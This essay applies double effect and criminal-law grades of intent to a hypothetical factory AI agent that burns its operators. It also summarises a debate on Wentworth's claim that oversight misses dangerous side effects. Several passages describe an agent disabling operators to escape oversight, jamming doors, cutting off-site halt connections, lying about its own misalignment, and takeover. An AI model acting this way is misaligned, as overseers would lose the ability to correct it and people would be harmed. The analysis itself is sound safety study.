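Scanlon thinks double effect appeals to us because we use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge how somebody else decided. Moschella reports Scanlon's example of a man who promises to sell his house to one buyer, then sells it to another for more money. Scanlon says the sale was wrong because the man had promised the house to the first buyer. We may want to say it was wrong because he was selfish, but Scanlon treats his selfishness as a flaw in how he made the decision.

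Kamm agrees, using a case about soldiers who are too lazy to defend their country. It needs them to set off a bomb that will kill unjust attackers. The bomb will also kill civilians, in numbers that the military need justifies, and those civilians make up a large part of an ethnic group. The soldiers set off the bomb only when they realise that it will destroy much of the group, which is what they want. Kamm thinks their intention is appalling but their act is permissible and should not be a crime, because the facts that justify the bombing still hold even though the soldiers don't care about them.

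She adds a case from ordinary life. A bystander sees a criminal attacking someone in the street. Stepping in would be too risky to be a duty, but the bystander recognises the attacker as an enemy, steps in, and injures him out of spite. We would not want the bystander to hold back just because the motive was bad.

Plan A is a poor test of this dispute because the agent had a chimney available, so burning two people was wrong whether or not it intended the harm. Kamm's case of a state that switches to attacks that are no more effective but destroy an ethnic group is a poor test for the same reason. We can condemn the switch without considering the state's intention, since it harms more civilians than the military aim requires.

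For a better test, suppose the chimney is blocked and the gas will explode and kill twenty neighbours unless it goes through the control room. Suppose too that saving the neighbours justifies injuring the operators, but that the agent opens the valve only to silence them. On Kamm's view, we should let it open the valve, though we could still criticise it for its reasons. She also allows that a bad intention may make a wrong act worse, so plan A might be worse in Setting 3, where the agent wants the loss of oversight, than in Setting 1, where it wants only the extra output.

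### Two defences of double effect

Moschella defends double effect against Scanlon and Uwe Steinhoff. She argues that choosing something, even as a means, commits the will to it and so shapes the person who chooses, whereas accepting a side effect does not. She also argues that absolute prohibitions can cover only what we intend, because nobody can avoid every unintended harm. For example, someone who spends the evening writing a paper neglects a friend.

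Moschella offers two versions of the trolley problem that differ only in intention. In both, the person on the side track is a politician whose policies the bystander at the lever considers harmful. One bystander diverts the trolley only to save the five, and the other does it both to save them and to get rid of the politician. Moschella thinks the second bystander acts wrongly. She asks us to imagine each of them explaining the death to the politician's husband, when only the first could honestly say that politics had nothing to do with it.

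Kamm reaches the opposite conclusion about a nearly identical case, in which a bystander diverts a trolley from five people only because the one person on the other track is an enemy. The husband's reaction doesn't settle the matter, because he might be judging the bystander rather than the act. And if the second bystander may not pull the lever, five people die because the wrong person was standing next to it, which is Thomson's objection about the doctor. Moschella could reply that we choose our intentions, so the bystander could set politics aside and pull the lever just to save the five. A person might manage that, but an agent that adds up the value of everything it expects could not.

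Moschella makes a stronger point against Scanlon's own account of the two bombers. Scanlon says the rules of war allow deadly force only for a military advantage such as destroying weapons or combatants. Moschella asks why demoralising the enemy by killing civilians shouldn't count as an advantage if it would end the war sooner. Scanlon takes the rule for granted, while she can explain it by saying that intending to kill is wrong. However, her explanation assumes natural law theory, in which certain kinds of act, defined partly by their intention, are always wrong, and she accepts that double effect depends entirely on a theory of that kind.

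Moschella also concedes that callousness can be as bad as intending harm. In two cases Steinhoff takes from Alexander Sarch, Alan burns down a house for money, knowing that someone inside will die, and Bobby burns one down because he is paid for the death. Both regret the death but prefer the money. Moschella agrees that they are equally culpable. By the same reasoning, the factory agent in Setting 1 could be as bad as the one in Setting 3.

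Another defence of double effect, which Frugé (2019) attributes to William FitzPatrick in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, makes permissibility depend on whether an acceptable intention was available, whatever the agent actually intended. An act is permissible if a good agent could do it for a sufficiently worthy end without intending anything illicit as a means. On this view, Thomson's doctor may give the drug because a kinder doctor could have given it to relieve the pain.

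Frugé objects that this leads to a contradiction. If a possible good intention is enough to make an act permissible, a possible bad one should be enough to make it impermissible, and someone could give the same injection with either intention. Frugé challenges FitzPatrick to explain why the good intention should count for more. One answer seems to be that the second principle would forbid almost everything, since people could do almost anything with a bad intention, including giving to charity. We need only one good argument to justify an act, and bad arguments for the same act don't weaken it.

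FitzPatrick's proposal works well for the factory. In Setting 3, plan A's only advantage over the chimney is that it silences the operators. If it silences them by burning them, no good agent could prefer plan A with an acceptable intention. In Setting 1, an agent could choose the plan with an acceptable intention, because it yields more output, but the extra output isn't worth two injuries. We can reach both conclusions without testing the agent.

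### Direct intent, oblique intent and recklessness

Criminal law does look at the agent's state of mind, and it grades what it finds. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, sets out the grades used in English law and matches them with the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted:

| Level | What it requires | Model Penal Code term |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The agent acts in order to bring about the result | Purpose |
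| Oblique intent | The result is a side effect that the agent knows is virtually certain | Knowledge |
| Recklessness | The agent knowingly takes an unreasonable risk of the result | Recklessness |
| Negligence | The agent should have been aware of the risk, even if it wasn't | Negligence |

The standard example of oblique intent comes from the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales. Someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not want to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb goes off. Ashton shows that the counterfactual definitions we applied to the factory count these deaths as unintended, even though the law is meant to allow them to be treated as murder.

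The House of Lords took decades to settle on virtual certainty as the threshold for intention. It once allowed a murder conviction for a result that the killer foresaw as merely "likely", and at another time considered whether "highly probable" was enough. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result, and they replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because the judge's words blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

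A later appeal made this less definite. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, youths had thrown a boy off a bridge after he said he couldn't swim. The prosecution said they did it to stop him identifying them as his robbers. The court held that the law did not yet define intention in terms of virtual certainty. A jury may therefore find intention from a defendant's foresight that a result was virtually certain, but that foresight is not the same thing as intention.

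### Oblique intent in the factory

Ashton turns oblique intent into a formula. Suppose an agent directly intends some result. It also obliquely intends a side effect if, by its own estimates, at least one of these conditions holds:

P(side effect | action) > C

P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

P is a probability, the vertical line means "given", and C is a threshold close to 1. Neither condition includes the agent's utility, so we need to know what the agent expected but not how much it valued each outcome.

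The second condition covers unreliable methods. In one of Ashton's examples, a bomb on a plane has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, so the first condition fails. But if the bomber succeeds in destroying the plane, they will certainly die, so the second condition holds.

Suppose the valve to the factory's control room sticks 40% of the time, and the gas burns the operators in 99% of the cases where it gets through. The probability of injury under plan A is then 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%, but it is 99% given that the agent succeeds in getting rid of the gas. With a threshold of 95%, the agent obliquely intended the injury in all three settings.

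The agent obliquely intends the harm however finely we divide the injury. The closeness problem makes it hard to prove direct intent against an agent that supposedly wanted only to get heat onto the operators' hands. To test for oblique intent, we can accept that description and ask how likely the agent thought pain and scarring would be if it got what it wanted. It thought they were virtually certain, so the defence fails.

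The counterfactual tests still matter when an injury is unlikely. Suppose the gas normally flows past the control room in a sealed pipe but leaks into the room one time in twenty. An agent that uses the pipe only to get rid of the gas is at most reckless. It does not obliquely intend the burns, because they are unlikely even if its plan succeeds. But an agent that uses the pipe in the hope of a leak intends the loss of oversight, and if it achieves that, the operators have certainly been burned, so the second condition holds. We need something like the reason test to tell these two agents apart.

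Ashton's definition of direct intent is less satisfactory. It requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe the result, and foresaw that its action could cause it. The agent must also have aimed at the result, either explicitly or implicitly, and it counts as aiming implicitly whenever some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this makes the injury directly intended even in Setting 1, since the chimney would have hurt nobody. It would also make the passengers' deaths directly intended, so few results would be left to count as only obliquely intended. Ashton defends the implicit version as a reflection of what courts do when they can't observe what a defendant was thinking. But the implicit version is then a rule about evidence, and the evidence for an aim is weak when the agent had another good reason for its choice.

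Oblique intent can also cover too much. A surgeon knows that an operation will wound the patient, and a father who throws his child from a burning building knows that the fall will cause terrible injuries. The law needs separate defences for such people, or an exception for someone whose purpose is to prevent the harm in question. No similar defence or exception would cover the factory agent, because it was protecting a production run.

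Proving recklessness takes less evidence of what the agent expected, but Ashton thinks it is harder to build safeguards against. A programmer has to decide which risks are reasonable, and that depends on how bad the outcome would be, since a 0.5% chance of killing someone is worse than the same chance of breaking a window. Small risks also add up when a machine repeats them. If each run carries an independent 0.5% chance of burning an operator, the chance of at least one burn in 500 runs is about 92%.

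All this concerns how the law would classify the agent's state of mind if the law applied to it. AI systems are not legal persons and can't commit crimes, so the practical question is usually about their owners and programmers. An owner who deliberately uses an AI to injure people is guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. If the AI learned to injure people by itself, the owner may be able to plead ignorance. Ashton suggests that a clear test of algorithmic intent would make that plea harder, because courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

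In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades at roughly 250 times the market rate, the court considered what the programmer who wrote the trading software knew. It could do so because the software always gave the same output for the same input. That approach is less suitable for a system that works out its own way of silencing people.

### What the agent will do next

Scanlon accepts that an intention can matter when it changes what we should expect to happen, as *intention and impermissibility* (2007), a discussion on a philosophy blog, points out. In Moschella's description of the two bombers, for example, the tactical bomber will attack when fewer civilians are around, or use a more accurate bomb if he has one, while the terror bomber steers towards the civilians.

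If replacement operators reach the factory's controls during the run and are as likely to halt it as the old operators were, an expected-utility maximiser in Setting 3 will again give up as much as 18 units of utility to disable them. If the run is half over and the chance of a halt is down to 10%, the run's expected utility is 81 with the replacements able to halt it and 90 with them disabled, so the agent will give up at most 9. In Setting 1 nobody was ever going to halt the run, so the agent has no reason to disable the replacements.

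The choice test can mislead us when we predict what an agent will do. It clears the agent in Setting 2, which would have chosen plan A even without the loss of oversight. Yet that agent would accept a loss of up to 22 to disable the replacements, more than the agent in Setting 3 would. The reason test is better for prediction, because a benefit that didn't determine one decision can still determine a later one.

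Ashton describes a carjacker who threatened to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys, and who argued that he therefore had no intention to kill. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument. An AI whose policy includes "disable anyone who might halt the run" has the same kind of conditional intention before any operator appears. Ashton suggests that deploying an AI committed to carrying out a crime in some future circumstance might already be an offence under the law of attempts.

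### Agents that don't care about oversight

Someone could object that this comparison makes the agent in Setting 1 sound safer than it is. Operators who lose control of a run by accident are just as unable to intervene when the agent makes a mistake as operators whom it silenced on purpose. An agent that is indifferent to oversight also has no reason to preserve it. In Setting 1, the agent would still have chosen plan A if it had produced 101 units instead of 110, so it would have given up all human control for one extra unit of output. On the next run, it will send the gas the same way and burn whoever is in the room.

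The objection is right about the danger. The reason for keeping the distinction is that the two agents need different remedies. Suppose we make one change at a time to the factory:

| Change | Agent in Setting 1 | Agent in Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| We improve the chimney so that it yields 111 | Uses the chimney (111 against 110) | Still burns the operators (90 against 88.8) |
| We give someone off-site the power to halt the run if the operators can't | Still burns the operators (110 against 100) | Uses the chimney (80 against 72) |
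| We add a bonus of 12 if the operators end the run able to halt it | Uses the chimney (112 against 110) | Uses the chimney (92 against 90) |

A better chimney fixes only the indifferent agent, and off-site control fixes only the one that wants to escape oversight. The bonus seems to fix both, but it fails in Setting 3 if the agent gets a chance to jam the control-room door during the chimney run. That agent would jam the door, because it would be giving up a run worth 92, including the bonus, for one worth 100. The agent in Setting 1 would have no reason to jam it, since it would lose its bonus and gain nothing. Off-site control has the same weakness as the bonus if the agent can find a way to cut the connection. An indifferent agent needs a reason to protect oversight, but an agent that gains from losing oversight will keep testing whatever protection we add.

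### Can an AI take power without thinking about resistance?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the indifferent kind of agent is the one to worry about. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) argues that an overseer won't catch a dangerous AI thinking about how to kill humans, because it won't be thinking about that. Wentworth compares us to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby and weren't trying to keep it alive, not because anyone plotted against it. An AI might likewise dump waste heat or remove the oxygen from the air to stop metal rusting, and we would die as a side effect. To raise the alarm, an overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan.

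A commenter, Buck, replied that Wentworth had conflated two claims. Buck mostly agreed that an AI would kill us because we were in its way, not out of malice. But he thought an AI probably wouldn't gain power merely as a side effect of doing something else. He argued that people will be watching for an AI that grabs power, so if they don't notice one, the obvious explanation is that the AI is working to stop them from noticing. Buck granted that a powerful enough AI could ignore us, as someone building a house can ignore the ants, but he thought things were much less likely to go wrong that way.

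Wentworth agreed that this was the crux. He expects artificial general intelligence to be that much more powerful than humans, and doesn't think the gap needs to be very large. He imagines himself in a policy dispute with a few dozen much less capable people. They might manage a small protest, but he would find and persuade the one or two officials who mattered. He could ignore the protest because those officials would ignore it too.

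Buck suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether it was misaligned and whether people would be happy with the results of its plans. If it could easily answer correctly but gave a false answer, it would probably be doing so on purpose. Wentworth replied that we don't know how to train an AI to take such a question literally, look up the answer in its own model of the world and report it, so its answer might have nothing to do with whether it was misaligned. Researchers could check its internal workings, correctly find no attempt to deceive, and mistakenly trust the answer.

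Ramana Kumar wanted the argument to address a serious attempt at oversight. Wentworth answered that overseers don't know which questions to ask, and that even asking "will we be happy with the outcome?" misses effects that people would hate but never notice. Another commenter, William_S, proposed rewarding an AI for criticisms of a plan that leave overseers unhappy with the plan's likely results. An AI might learn to make good plans look bad, but he considered that problem hard, not hopeless.

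Rohin Shah probably made the strongest argument against Wentworth. As long as humans can switch an AI off, its easiest plans often involve something revealing, such as asking them for more resources. If a misaligned AI avoids those plans in favour of harder ones, the natural explanation is that the easy plans would lead people to notice the misalignment and shut it down. An AI that chooses its plans for this reason is thinking about how to deceive people. If it avoids the easy plans by habit, its training must have produced the habit, and overseers might have spotted it then. Shah had more sympathy for Wentworth's view when the AI runs on computers that nobody oversees.

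Two others doubted that an AI could overlook us. Donald Hobson said that a superhuman AI would track the important consequences of its actions, including that removing the oxygen would cause human extinction. Wentworth answered, "Lazy data structures", meaning that a program need not work out a detail until it needs it. Kaj_Sotala pointed out that humans are a major influence on the world and a source of resources, so a plan for taking over the world would be strange if it never considered them. Wentworth agreed that an AI might well work with people and use them, but he didn't expect them to resist meaningfully, because they mostly watch symbols of status and an AI would want control of things they don't track.

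Suppose an AI factory agent chooses plans purely for their output. One plan in fifty happens to disable the operators for good. Otherwise, there is a 20% chance per run that they notice something wrong and shut the agent down permanently. Each run then has a 2% chance of an accidental escape and a 19.6% chance (0.98 × 20%) of a shutdown, so the agent escapes before they stop it only about 9% of the time. If the operators notice something wrong in only 1% of runs, that rises to about 67%. Buck and Shah are therefore right about a factory with alert operators, where an agent that regularly escapes is probably taking them into account, but Wentworth is right about a factory where people rarely understand what they are looking at.

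The commenter leogao sorted the possibilities by what the AI knows and wants, much as criminal law does:

- The AI may cause the catastrophe on purpose, for example to avoid a shutdown, and try to get round our oversight. Oversight and tools for inspecting its reasoning are aimed at this case.
- It may realise that its plan will kill people and not care. We would then want a reliable way to get it to tell us what it knows, a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge.
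- It may not realise what its plan will do, in which case it has nothing to tell us. Some of these failures come from negligence, and others could happen even to an AI that was trying its hardest to avoid harm.

An AI can also move from one category to another. As leogao notes, an AI that knows we will shut it down once it admits that a plan is deadly has an incentive to find plans whose dangers it can't see, or to stop us from shutting it down. The factory agent in Setting 1 is indifferent to its operators only because they never halt a run. If they start halting runs that would burn someone, it will have a reason to silence them.
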